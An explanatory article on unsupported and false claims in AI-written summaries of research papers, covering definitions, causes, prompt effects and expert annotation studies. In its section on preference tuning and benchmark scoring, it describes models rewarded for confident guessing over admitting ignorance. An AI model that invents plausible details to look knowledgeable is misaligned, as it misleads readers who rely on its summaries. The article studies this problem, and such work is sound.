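# Factual errors and unsupported claims in AI summaries of research papers, and how they are detected

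## What it means for a summary to be supported by its paper

AI summaries of research papers sometimes contain statements that the paper does not support. For example, a summary might give the wrong sample size, or apply a finding about one group of patients to everybody. These errors are hard to notice because wrong sentences read as smoothly as correct ones, and many people use a summary because they have not read the paper.

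Programs summarise in two ways. An extractive summariser copies sentences unchanged from the source text. It can still mislead, for instance by omitting the caveat that followed a result, but each of its sentences appears in the paper. An abstractive summariser writes new sentences. Its summaries are usually shorter and easier to read, but nothing in the method guarantees that they match the source.

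For several years the usual abstractive summariser was an encoder-decoder system, a neural network in two parts. The encoder converts the input into lists of numbers that represent each word in its context. The decoder writes the summary one word at a time, using those numbers and the words already written to compute how probable every word in its vocabulary is as the next one. Developers train the network on thousands of documents, each paired with a human-written reference summary, adjusting it to make the reference's words more probable. For research papers the reference is usually the paper's own abstract. The PubMed dataset, which *Less is More* (Paraskevopoulou, Passali and Tsoumakas, 2026) lists among the most widely used, pairs about 133,000 article bodies with their abstracts. Early networks could take in only a limited length of text, so developers cut papers short, fed them in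 by chunks or picked out passages beforehand.

In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) compared several designs for summarization systems on BBC news articles. One could copy words directly from the article. Another started from BERT, a network that Google had already trained on a large body of general text, so its summaries could draw on knowledge from outside the article.

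A large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, also produces text piece by piece. Its developers train it on a vast range of writing and then on following instructions, so it can summarise a paper that a user pastes in without special training on papers and abstracts. The prose is much better than it was, but *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes 2024 models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 as fluent summarisers whose output still includes content that the source doesn't support.

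### Faithful and factual

A summary is faithful if it states only what its source supports, and factual if what it states is true. The two usually go together, but a summary can be one without the other. Suppose a paper correctly describes its patients as adults but misprints their daily dose as 50 mg when they took 5 mg. A summary sentence that says the patients were adults is both faithful and factual, and one that says they were children is neither. A sentence that gives the dose as 50 mg is faithful but not factual, and one that gives it as 5 mg is factual but not faithful.

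| | True of the world | False of the world |
|---|---|---|
| The paper supports it | "The patients were adults." Faithful and factual | "The patients took 50 mg a day." Faithful but false |
| The paper does not support it | "The patients took 5 mg a day." True but unfaithful | "The patients took 500 mg a day." Neither faithful nor factual |

The sentence with 5 mg is unfaithful even though it corrects the paper's mistake, because it would mislead a reader who wants to know what the authors reported. Nobody can discover that the 50 mg is an error by comparing the summary with the paper, however carefully, because that requires access to the trial's records.

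Real summaries do contain true but unfaithful statements. One article in the BBC collection covered Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London without giving the year of the election. A system that Maynez and colleagues tested correctly added that it was in 2016. The same sentence called him Zac Goldwin and said he was seeking the Labour nomination, though he was a Conservative. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) describes an article that mentioned only a "Mr Juncker", whom the summary correctly identified as Jean-Claude Juncker, President of the European Commission. How often such additions are true depends on the system and on what is counted. Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% were false. Cao and colleagues looked only at items such as names, dates and numbers in the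 output of one later system, and found that about half were true. Researchers disagree about whether a checker should accept the true ones.

### Contradiction, addition and entailment

An unsupported claim either contradicts the source or adds something the source does not establish. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) illustrate both with news items about vaccines. In the first, the summary contradicts the source by dating the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021, when the source says 2019. In the second, the summary adds that China has begun clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which may be true, but nothing in the source supports or contradicts it.

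Researchers call contradictions intrinsic hallucinations and additions extrinsic hallucinations, although the definitions vary slightly between authors. Maynez and colleagues class an error as intrinsic when the system garbles source material. One summary of the Goldsmith article called his rival Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". The article mentions Khan and the mayoralty, so they count the error as intrinsic. But the article doesn't rule out that Khan once held the office, so the claim would be extrinsic under the definition that Ji and colleagues use.

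All these labels are based on entailment. One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must accept the second. Entailment is directional. For example, "the trial enrolled 240 adults" entails "the trial enrolled more than 200 adults", but not the reverse. A summary sentence is supported if the source entails it, a contradiction if the source entails its denial, and an addition if the source entails neither.

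Requiring strict logical entailment would fail many harmless sentences, because almost any paraphrase relies on some common knowledge. In practice, checkers use a looser test, roughly whether a competent reader of the source would conclude that the sentence is true. They can choose how strict to make this test. *Averaging Bias* (2026) sets a strict rule for an LLM that grades summaries: a sentence passes only if the source directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it. One unsupported detail therefore fails the whole sentence, and doubtful cases also fail.

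Researchers use "hallucination" to mean different things, so the word alone is a poor guide to what a study measured. As Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) recount in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, in early work on machine translation it meant output unrelated to the sentence being translated. Summarisation researchers then used it for claims the source doesn't support, and as LLMs spread it came to cover false statements of any kind. Liu, Gangal and colleagues give the example of a model that is shown a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and asked where Holmes lives. The model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. This answer is true but contradicts the passage, so a summarisation researcher might call it a hallucination when someone working on general question answering might not.

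The meaning of "hallucination" has still not settled. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed papers from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025 with the word in their titles. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error, which is close to the meaning they favour. "Factual" is also ambiguous, because some authors use it to mean agreement with the source. Two published "hallucination rates" may therefore measure very different things, and "unsupported claim" is the safer term. References to papers that do not exist are a separate problem, since the source itself is missing. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate from an audit of 111 million references that 146,932 such references entered four large paper collections in 2025.

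### A worked example

The following abstract is invented, as are the summary sentences in the table below it.

> We randomly assigned 240 adults aged 60 to 75 with mild insomnia to take melatonin or a placebo every night for eight weeks. Among participants who kept a regular bedtime, the melatonin group fell asleep 12 minutes sooner on average than the placebo group. Among the others, we found no difference between the groups.

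| Summary sentence | What happened | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "In a trial of about two months, older adults with mild insomnia and a regular bedtime fell asleep sooner on melatonin than on a placebo." | Reworded, nothing added | Supported |
| "The trial enrolled 420 adults." | Wrong number | Contradiction |
| "Among participants with a regular bedtime, those on melatonin took 12 minutes longer to fall asleep." | Reversed direction | Contradiction |
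| "Participants on melatonin fell asleep 12 minutes sooner on average than those on the placebo." | Lost condition | Contradiction, through overgeneralisation |
| "Melatonin helps people with insomnia who keep a regular bedtime to fall asleep sooner." | Too broad | Addition, through overgeneralisation |
| "Melatonin is a hormone that the body produces mainly at night." | True, but absent from the abstract | Addition |

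Overgeneralisation means stating a conclusion more broadly than the source does, and it can also fall under either of the other two labels. The summary sentence that lost its condition gives the 12 minutes as the average for everyone on melatonin. This contradicts the abstract, which reports no difference for participants without a regular bedtime. If the abstract's last sentence were removed, the same summary sentence would be an addition, because the abstract would contain nothing about those participants.

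The claim about "people with insomnia" keeps the condition but omits the age range, the mildness of the insomnia, and the eight-week period. It also changes the past tense to the present, which turns the result of one trial into a general rule about melatonin. That rule may be correct, but a trial in people over 60 cannot show that it holds for 25-year-olds.

*How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer set of labels, sorting sentences that misreport a cited paper into nine kinds. Most of the rows above have a counterpart there: "numeric error", "opposite", "over-generalization" and "no evidence". The paper treats wrong numbers and reversals as errors that a checker can spot without much understanding of the text, while over-generalisation requires understanding. In one example, a sentence widens a finding about Twitter to all social media, and nothing in its wording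 signals the error. Another label, "partial evidence", covers sentences that the cited paper supports only in part. This error is common in summaries that pack several results into one line.

### What is different about research papers

Much of the early work on these errors used news. Research papers add difficulties of their own, the most pervasive being that their authors qualify their claims. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, used an LLM to look for hedges, words like "might" that signal caution, in thousands of articles from eight journals. In most of the journals, nearly every article used them. A summary that turns "may reduce pain" into "reduces pain" changes the claim, even though every number and noun still matches the paper. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*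 (2025) raises the case of doctors who rely on chatbot summaries of clinical trials and prescribe an unsuitable treatment because the summaries left out the restrictions on the result.

Many of the numbers in a paper appear only in tables or figures. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that tables may hold results that the prose never repeats, and that the main text may discuss only part of a figure. Yet the standard datasets for this work leave out tables and figures. A checker given only the remaining text can find no support for a number that a summariser copied correctly from a table in the full paper.

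A summary can also present another study's result as the paper's own. Suppose the introduction to the melatonin paper cites an earlier trial in which participants fell asleep 30 minutes sooner. A summary that gives 30 minutes as the new trial's finding is wrong, even though it agrees almost word for word with a sentence in the paper. To catch the error, a checker has to know whose result the sentence reports. Computational linguists have a method for this called argumentative zoning, which, as *Generating Extractive Summaries of Scientific Paradigms* (2014) explains, labels each sentence of a paper by its role in the argument, with classes such as Own, Other and Background. Researchers who took part in the study *From Verification Burden to Trusted Collaboration* (2025) complained that LLMs often misattribute findings.

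### Abstract or full text

Unlike a news article, a research paper has at least two texts that could serve as the source for a summary, the abstract and the full text. In the journal *eLife*, the average abstract is 217 tokens long (tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model processes) and the average article is 14,046, according to *Abstracts or full text?* (Evgin, Karadeniz and Yıldız, 2026). Among the plain-language summary systems reviewed in that paper, some read only the abstract, some also read the conclusions or retrieved passages, and some read the full text.

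More text does not always give a better summary. In one set of tests, abstracts gave better results overall than full articles, but the two models tested were very small, with about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), so the result is weak evidence about the LLMs most people use. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) found that most of the weakest models improved when given only abstracts, one of them by 24.8% in accuracy, while the best models usually did better with full texts; DeepSeek R1 gained 4.8%. Even so, many tools use only abstracts because publishers' licences block access to the full articles.

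The choice between the abstract and the full paper also determines which claims count as errors. Suppose the melatonin summary also said "No participant reported a serious side effect," and this statement appeared in the paper's results section but not in its abstract. The sentence would be an addition when checked against the abstract, but supported when checked against the full paper. A study that gives a model whole papers and checks its summaries against the abstracts will therefore count correct details as errors.

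Abstracts do not always agree with their papers. Li, Abbade and colleagues (2017), in *A scoping review of comparisons between abstracts and full reports*, gathered 17 studies of biomedical and psychological research and found a median inconsistency of 39%, ranging from 4% to 78%. That median overstates the problem for published papers, because 11 of the 17 studies compared conference abstracts with articles that came out later, sometimes years later, when the sample or the analysis could have changed. One of the studies that compared abstracts with the body of the same article covered 400 psychology articles. On average, 13% of the abstracts contained something that conflicted with the body or did not appear in it. Another covered 72 clinical trials whose main result was not statistically significant. In 58% of them, the abstract's conclusions still put a favourable spin on the treatment.

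Abstracts also tend to sound more certain than discussion sections. In six of the eight journals Thelwall examined, an LLM rated the main claim as weakest in the discussion section and stronger in the abstract; the exceptions were the humanities and social science journals. All eight journals come from one publisher and a single model gave the ratings, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction is consistent with the surveys of spin. A summariser that reads only the abstract can therefore reproduce its claim exactly, and pass every check against the abstract, but still make the result sound more certain than it does in the discussion section.

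## Why summarisers add claims the paper does not make

A summariser that repeats an overconfident abstract passes on an error already in its source, but other unsupported claims have no basis in the source. Researchers trace these to training examples and methods, gaps in the text the summariser receives, and the way developers score its output. In *Hallucinations in LLMs*, Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) sort the causes by stage into data, training and inference (when the finished model produces text), and note that a weakness from one stage can make another worse. Experiments support the role of flawed training examples, but several of the other explanations rest mainly on mathematics or plausible reasoning.

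### The training objective

Because encoder-decoder systems and LLMs both write one word (or token) at a time, the probability of a whole summary is a product of next-word probabilities:

P(summary | source) = P(word 1 | source) × P(word 2 | source, word 1) × P(word 3 | source, words 1 and 2) × …

To make the reference summary more probable, developers of encoder-decoder systems minimise the negative logarithm of this product, the log loss, which is a sum:

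log loss = −log P(word 1 | source) − log P(word 2 | source, word 1) − …

The loss would be zero if the network gave every word of the reference a probability of 1. It grows without limit as the probability of any reference word approaches zero.

The training loss measures how well the network predicts the reference summary. The network uses the source to make that prediction, but the loss does not measure whether the summary agrees with the source. If the reference contains a fact that is missing from the source, the network can reduce its loss on that fact only by becoming more likely to write facts of that kind. Maynez and colleagues make the same point, writing that training on reference summaries "does not necessarily reward models for being faithful".

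Suppose the developers pair article bodies with abstracts but cut each body short. In the invented melatonin trial, the cut removes the passage that gives the sample size, but the abstract still begins "We randomly assigned 240 adults". The network cannot work out the number that follows "We randomly assigned", so it can learn only how abstracts usually continue. The table gives made-up frequencies for the next word and the probabilities that two possible networks assign to it.

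| Next word | Share of training abstracts | Network that matches the shares | Network that usually omits the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| "100" (the commonest number) | 24% | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| "240" | 2% | 0.02 | 0.0025 |
| Any other number | 54% | 0.54 | 0.0675 |
| "adults" (no number given) | 20% | 0.20 | 0.90 |

For the melatonin abstract, the first network's loss on "240" is −ln 0.02, or 3.91, and the cautious network's is −ln 0.0025, or 5.99. The cautious network does better when an abstract gives no number, with a loss of 0.11 against 1.61, but only a fifth of the abstracts give no number. Its average loss over all the abstracts is about 1.36 higher, so training favours the first network.

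Given a new paper whose sample size is also missing from the input, the first network writes "We randomly assigned 100 adults" if it always picks the most probable word. If it instead draws words at random in proportion to their probabilities, it gives a number in 80% of its summaries, and most of those numbers are wrong. The network has correctly learned that abstracts usually state a sample size, so it states one even when the input doesn't include it.

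The arithmetic is certain, but its importance depends on how often real reference summaries contain facts missing from their source texts. In *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, Kang and Hashimoto (2020) studied Gigaword, a collection that pairs news text with headlines. They classified 300 headlines by hand and found that 35% required a fact that the text did not contain. In one pair about Microsoft unveiling a new operating system, the headline includes the day, Thursday, which is missing from the text. Headlines with such additions were also harder to predict, with an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the rest.

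Kang and Hashimoto used that difference in a method that first trains a network on all the pairs, then continues training while ignoring the pairs with the highest loss. Human raters judged the resulting headlines more accurate than those from the standard methods, and about as accurate as those written by people. This is experimental evidence that the log loss contributes to the problem, though only for headlines.

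The remedy has worked less well elsewhere. *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (2024) applied it to BART, a pretrained encoder-decoder system, and found that many outputs still contained names or other items absent from the source. Clean and flawed examples had nearly the same loss, so dropping the high-loss examples left many flawed ones in the training data.

### Flawed training pairs

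In the melatonin example, the abstract was accurate, and the pair was flawed only because part of the article was missing. Other references contain facts that were never in the paired text. For the BBC collection, journalists wrote each reference as the introduction to an article, and the rest of the article often doesn't repeat the information in the introduction. Maynez and colleagues found unsupported content in 76.9% of these human-written references. The systems trained on them produced unsupported content in 73% to 79% of their summaries.

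The similar rates suggest that the systems learned to add unsupported claims from the references. This is only a correlation, because all the systems were trained on the same collection and there was no cleaner one for comparison. The references also can't explain all the errors. By the study's definition, 17% to 20% of the system summaries contained an intrinsic error, meaning that they misrepresented source material, compared with 7.4% of the references, which journalists wrote.

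Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled test on hospital records in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*. The source was the section of each record that describes the patient's stay, and the reference summary was the instructions a doctor wrote for the patient. Two sixth-year medical students checked 100 of these summaries and marked 286 unsupported items. The researchers then made a second version of the set in which they removed or replaced every marked item.

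They fine-tuned Llama 2, a 2023 model, on the original 100 pairs and, separately, on the cleaned 100. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a small set of examples. They also gave GPT-4 a prompt with five original pairs, five cleaned pairs or no pairs. Each setup summarised the same 20 new records, and the students marked the summaries in shuffled order so that they could not tell which model had written each one.

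| Model | Examples | Unsupported items per summary | Key facts missing per summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 100 original | 2.60 | 3.77 |
| Llama 2 | 100 cleaned | 1.55 | 3.73 |
| GPT-4 | 5 original | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4 | 5 cleaned | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4 | None | 0.45 | 0.82 |

For Llama 2 this is good evidence of cause and effect, since the two versions differed only in their examples. Almost all of the improvement was a drop in unsupported additions. Unsupported mentions of medical conditions fell from 16 to 7 across the 20 summaries, while contradictions went from 3 to 4. The improvement didn't come from saying less, since the number of missing key facts hardly changed.

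The GPT-4 result is much weaker. Its summaries contained 14 items with the original examples and 8 with the cleaned ones, a difference Hegselmann and colleagues call marginal. The counts also depend on difficult judgements. The two students, working separately, both marked only 59% of the items in the generated summaries and settled the rest by discussion.

Most of the 286 items were probably not mistakes by the doctors, who had seen the patients and could draw on the whole record, whereas the model received only one section of it. The same mechanism is likely to affect summaries of papers. Researchers know the whole study when they write the abstract, but a summariser trained on a shortened version of the paper must predict details it has never received.

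But the effect should be smaller where developers train on complete papers and their abstracts, because an abstract is supposed to summarise its paper. Most of the psychology abstracts described above agreed with their articles, whereas the doctor-written texts averaged nearly three unsupported items each. Most people also now use general LLMs, which don't need fine-tuning on papers and abstracts. GPT-4 still produced nine unsupported items in 20 summaries when it was given no examples, so the flawed pairs in this experiment cannot explain those items.

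### Missing input

Early systems cut papers short because self-attention, the operation by which a network relates each token of a text to every other, requires a lot of computation. Afzal, Vladika and colleagues (2023) explain in *Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive Summarization and How to Overcome them* that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 512 tokens requires about 262,000 comparisons, whereas the average *eLife* article, at about 14,000 tokens, requires about 197 million. Developers therefore typically kept only the first 512 tokens, which is less than 4% of an article of that length and would seldom include the results.

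Later designs compared each token mainly with its neighbours and a few tokens elsewhere. Two of these were BigBird, which could take in 4,096 tokens, and the Longformer Encoder-Decoder, which could take in about 16,000, enough for the average *eLife* article. Afzal and colleagues describe truncation as a problem but do not measure how many unsupported claims it caused. The link between truncation and errors is an inference from the training objective. The inference is strong for details such as sample sizes, which a system cannot report reliably if it never receives them.

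Current LLMs accept much longer inputs, but text can still be lost before it reaches the model. Software that converts a PDF into plain text may scramble or drop its tables. An upload may also fail altogether, so that the model receives the request for a summary and perhaps a file name, but no paper. Both failures could plausibly lead a model to add unsupported claims, but measured error rates for either are hard to find, so how often this happens is unknown.

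Models can produce specific details without any information to base them on. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. This is an anecdote about one model, and the question was not a request for a summary, but a model asked to summarise a paper that failed to upload is in a similar situation.

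*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) models a contest in which a person compares answers from two systems, only one of which has the relevant information. Each system gains when the person picks its answer. In the basic version of the model, the answers invented by the system without the information have the same overall distribution as the true ones. If that held for summaries, a summary of a paper that failed to load would give a typical sample size and a typical result, so the user could not tell it was invented by looking for implausible details. This is a mathematical result about an idealised contest, not an observation of real summarisers.

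### Knowledge from pretraining

A summary can include facts that the model learned during pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text from a very large collection. One example is the earlier example's remark that melatonin is a hormone. Afzal and colleagues write that knowledge from pretraining is the usual source of hallucinations.

The best comparison in Maynez and colleagues' study gives that claim little support. Two of their systems had nearly the same design, but one started from random weights and the other from BERT's pretrained weights. With BERT, 26.9% of summaries were entirely faithful, against 20.7% without it. Summaries that were unfaithful but true rose from 4.6% to 7.8%. The share with at least one addition was slightly lower with BERT, at 64.1% against 68.1%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

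So in this case, pretraining made the summaries more faithful overall, and the claims they added beyond the article were more often correct. The comparison is close to a controlled test. But BERT is tiny by present standards, and current LLMs have far more knowledge available, so pretraining may affect their summaries differently.

Kalai and colleagues explain mathematically why pretraining also produces false statements. Their argument compares writing with an easier task, sorting plausible statements into valid and invalid ones. Any model can serve as a sorter: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. They prove that

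error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures miscalibration. A model is well calibrated in this sense if the statements above the threshold come up as often in its own output as in the training text. Pretraining keeps δ small, because if the two rates differed, the model could lower its loss simply by scaling those probabilities up or down.

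With birthdays, for example, each person has 364 wrong dates and only one right one, so V/E is close to zero. If a person's birthday never occurs in the training text, the model cannot sort the right date from the wrong ones better than chance, so its error rate at sorting is about a half and the bound on its error rate when writing approaches 100%. Kalai and colleagues also derive a rule for facts that follow no pattern. Under this rule, if 20% of birthdays occur exactly once in the training text, a newly pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

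Studies of memory in LLMs fit this account. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites several that found LLMs fabricate more about concepts that are rarer in their pretraining data. In its own tests, models behaved on nonexistent concepts much as they did on rare ones. A new paper's findings are an extreme case of rarity, since they cannot have appeared in the training text.

A summariser, however, doesn't have to recall a paper's results, because they are normally in its input. The theorem still applies when the prompt contains a whole paper, but the bound then depends on how well the model can tell valid from invalid statements about that paper. With the text available, this should be much easier than telling correct birthdays from incorrect ones. The theorem therefore predicts many errors where information is missing or hard to interpret, but it doesn't give an error rate for ordinary summaries. Kalai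 and colleagues also stress that the errors are inevitable only for models that have had no training beyond pretraining. A system could in principle answer the questions it can and say "I don't know" to the rest.

### Preference tuning and scores that favour guessing

After pretraining, developers usually tune an LLM on people's preferences. Raters compare pairs of answers, and the developers adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones raters prefer. One common method first trains a separate reward model to predict the raters' choices. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) draws on earlier research about raters to argue that, because they often prefer confident, fluent answers, a plausible invention can earn a higher reward than an admission of ignorance.

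Tuning of this kind can also reduce errors. Kalai and colleagues cite work in which it led models to repeat fewer conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But they also reproduce an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4's probabilities for multiple-choice answers closely matched its success rate before reinforcement learning and matched it less closely afterwards. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* further complicates the argument, because in its model comparing answers can give the better-informed system a reason to report the truth. In the basic version of that model, the invented answers also do not, on the whole, lean towards what the user already believes.

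The same preference for confidence might help to explain overgeneralisation. "Melatonin helps people with insomnia to fall asleep sooner" sounds more useful than a sentence that adds the age range, the eight weeks and the regular bedtime, so a rater who hasn't read the paper could easily prefer it. To test this conjecture, researchers would need to give the same papers to one model before and after preference tuning and compare how broadly it stated the conclusions.

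Kalai and colleagues put more weight on how developers score their models. They compare LLMs with students in an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or a blank. A student who is 10% sure should still guess, because a guess earns 0.1 points on average and a blank earns none. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. Developers who choose the models and methods with the highest scores will therefore tend to choose those that guess.

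*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the argument published in *Nature* in 2026, adds an experiment with four models from 2025. The researchers used 4,326 factual questions to test a simple method for reducing errors, in which the model answers each question twice and gives no final answer if it judges the two inconsistent. Based on the published scores, Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9%. Its correct answers also fell, from 71% to 61%, so the safer version would rank lower on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers. The same happened with GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

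When the researchers stated in the prompt how they would score wrong answers and abstentions, the method improved the scores of all four models. The experiment shows that ordinary scoring gives developers a reason to reject a method that reduces errors, but not how many of the models' errors such scoring has caused. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes a related criticism of the 2025 analysis, which names both missing knowledge and the incentive to answer as causes but does not separate their effects.

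Summarising also differs from an exam, where each question requires a particular fact. A summariser can leave out a doubtful detail and still write a good summary, so it has less incentive to guess unless its score depends on matching a reference. ROUGE, for many years the standard score for summaries, works this way. In its basic form, it measures the share of the reference's words, or short sequences of words, that also occur in the summary. If the reference is the paper's abstract, a guessed sample size raises the score when it matches the abstract and doesn't lower it when it doesn't match.

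### Changing the prompt

Users can't control training, but they can change the prompt and, in some tools, the temperature, which sets how random the word choice is. In a small pilot study, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, Jaaouine and King (2025) tested whether the prompt affects how closely summaries follow their source. They gave six open models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, eight yeast biotechnology abstracts rather than full papers, which they expected to exceed the models' input limits.

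Each model summarised each abstract with seven prompts, which produced 336 summaries. The simplest prompt was the word "Summarise" followed by the abstract. A second asked for a "concise abstract", and a third also listed the sections to include. The other four ended by repeating one or two sentences of the abstract. Two of these repeated the sentences closest in meaning to the words "result", "method" and "conclusion", and the other two repeated sentences that the researchers' software picked at random from the rest.

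Jaaouine and King compared every summary with its abstract using six automatic measures. Three are versions of ROUGE, and the other three allow for synonyms or similarity of meaning. The table gives the average of all six, where a higher score means a closer match.

| Prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| "Summarise" | 0.545 |
| Request for a concise abstract | 0.505 |
| Request for a concise abstract with named sections | 0.576 |
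| One key sentence repeated | 0.594 |
| Two key sentences repeated | 0.632 |
| One random sentence repeated | 0.646 |
| Two random sentences repeated | 0.680 |

Repetition clearly raised the overlap in wording, and two statistical tests supported the effect. Fuller instructions brought no reliable gain, and asking for a concise abstract lowered the scores for similarity of meaning. Jaaouine and King conclude that prompts are a practical way to reduce hallucinations, but their results don't establish this because overlap is only a proxy for faithfulness.

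Measures of word overlap, such as ROUGE, can score a false summary above a correct one. In an example from Afzal and colleagues, the reference is "Berlin is the capital of Germany". The false summary "Berlin is not the capital of Germany" contains every word of the reference, so it scores 100% on single words, and it scores 80% on pairs of neighbouring words. The correct paraphrase "The German capital city is Berlin" scores only 67% on single words. In a study by Maynez and colleagues, the correlation between ROUGE and human judgements of faithfulness was at most 0.2, where 1 would be perfect agreement. BERTScore, which compares meanings, did no better.

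Those weak correlations come from comparisons with reference summaries, many of which contained unsupported facts themselves. The pilot compared summaries directly with their source, which is fairer but lets a summariser raise its score by copying. The longest abstract had about 304 tokens and the researchers allowed summaries of up to 300, so a model could reproduce almost any abstract in full. Asking for a concise summary may lower the overlap just by making the summary shorter.

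Given the results for random sentences, copying or greater length is a likely explanation. Jaaouine and King also measured the overlap between each summary and the two key sentences alone. Repeating those sentences in the prompt raised the average score from 0.363 to 0.411, while repeating two other sentences raised it to 0.502. If repetition worked by drawing the models' attention to important content, repeating the key sentences should have raised the score more. Jaaouine and King acknowledge that nobody compared the 336 summaries with the abstracts claim by claim. The pilot therefore does not show whether the repeated sentences prevented any unsupported claims.

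## What experts find when they check summaries line by line

To count unsupported claims, someone has to read each summary beside its source and mark the statements that the source doesn't support, a process called annotation. ROUGE and similar scores can't do this. Annotation is slow and expensive, and checkers often disagree, but no other method measures the problem more directly. Even so, reported error rates run from zero to more than 80%, because studies test different summarisers and also differ in what they check, what they check it against and what they count as an error.

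### How an annotation study works

Researchers choose a sample of source texts and have one or more systems summarise them. They then recruit checkers and decide which text counts as the source, how much of the summary each label covers, and which labels the checkers can use. They also need a rule for combining several checkers' labels into one result.

Maynez and colleagues studied one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC news articles. Each article had four machine summaries and the journalist's own introduction. Three trained checkers read all 2,500, highlighted any words that the article didn't support, and labelled them intrinsic or extrinsic, ignoring the quality of the writing. An error counted only if all three had highlighted at least one word in common. Of the summaries from the best system, which was built on BERT, 26.9% counted as faithful, including any in which only one or two checkers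 saw an error.

In a second round, three checkers searched Wikipedia and Google to check whether the unfaithful summaries were nevertheless true. Over 90% of the unsupported content was counted as false, but this figure includes doubtful cases, because a summary counted as true only if all three checkers said it was.

Highlighting words is practical for a single sentence but laborious for a 200-word summary of a paper. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 162 papers about systems that write summaries of 150 words or more. In 73% of them, nobody had checked the long summaries by hand. Of the rest, 37 had people judge each summary as a whole, and only six had them judge smaller units.

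Krishna and colleagues then compared the two approaches on the same 120 summaries, some of science fiction stories and some of biomedical papers. In the first approach, three people each gave a whole summary a single score. In the second, three people marked every clause as supported or not, and the score was a simple share:

faithfulness score = supported clauses ÷ all clauses

On a 100-point scale, scores for a biomedical paper had a standard deviation between checkers of 11.8 points when whole summaries were scored and 7.3 when each clause was judged separately. For the stories, it fell from 18.5 to 6.8. Part of this drop occurs because averaging many small judgements smooths out individual lapses. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order, so checking by clause mainly makes the scores more consistent and shows where the errors are. Checking a random half of the clauses can also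 be enough to rank the summaries, since it gave nearly the same order as checking all of them, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 means an identical order).

Reliable checkers can be hard to find. In *Generating (Factual?) Narrative Summaries of RCTs*, Wallace, Saha and colleagues (2020) tried out three people with medical training on 50 summaries of clinical trials. They kept only one, because the other two gave high scores to everything, including summaries that plainly conflicted with the text they were supposed to match.

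### Systems trained on trials and papers

The summaries in that study came from BART, the pretrained encoder-decoder system. Wallace and colleagues trained it on reviews from Cochrane, an international organisation that specialises in systematic reviews, which gather and assess all the trials on a medical question. BART received the titles and abstracts of the trials in a review, about ten on average, and learned to write the paragraph stating the reviewers' conclusions. Its input was limited to 1,024 tokens, which excluded much of the abstracts' text.

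The doctor the researchers kept rated the summaries that five versions of the system wrote for 100 reviews, without knowing which version had written each one. Between 88 and 97 of each version's 100 summaries read well, but only 34 to 54 agreed moderately or strongly with the reviewers' conclusions. For the best version, software had marked the passages in the input that described the patients, treatments, outcomes and main findings. An otherwise identical version without these marks had the fewest summaries that agreed, 34.

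These figures don't directly measure the rate of unsupported claims. BART summarized the trials' abstracts, but the doctor compared each summary with the reviewers' conclusions. Cochrane reviewers weigh the quality of each trial and try to discount any spin in its report. The doctor would therefore mark down a summary that repeated the abstracts faithfully but disagreed with the reviewers.

The figures also depend heavily on one person's strictness. When a second doctor, one of the study's authors, rated the summaries for ten further reviews, his scores were on average 1.62 points higher on a five-point scale. Agreement between the two doctors was close to what chance would produce. They differed most often when the reviewers had said that reliable evidence was lacking but hinted at a benefit, and the summary mentioned only the lack of evidence. Such a summary could be judged either consistent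 with the review or seriously incomplete. Both doctors' scores ranked the five versions in broadly the same order, so the comparison between versions is more trustworthy than the totals.

Three years later, in *Automatically Summarizing Evidence from Clinical Trials*, Ramprasad and Marshall (2023) described a prototype that finds the trials relevant to a question and summarises them with models based on BART. They judged it still unfit for medical use because it so often introduced unsupported statements.

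A system can avoid such statements by copying from the paper. In the biomedical part of Krishna and colleagues' experiment, an encoder-decoder system called LongT5 scored higher for faithfulness than the papers' own abstracts. But 87% of the word pairs in its summaries also occurred in the paper, compared with 54% for the abstracts. When the researchers stopped the systems from copying any run of six words, the abstracts scored higher. A low error rate therefore means little unless we also know how much the system rewrote.

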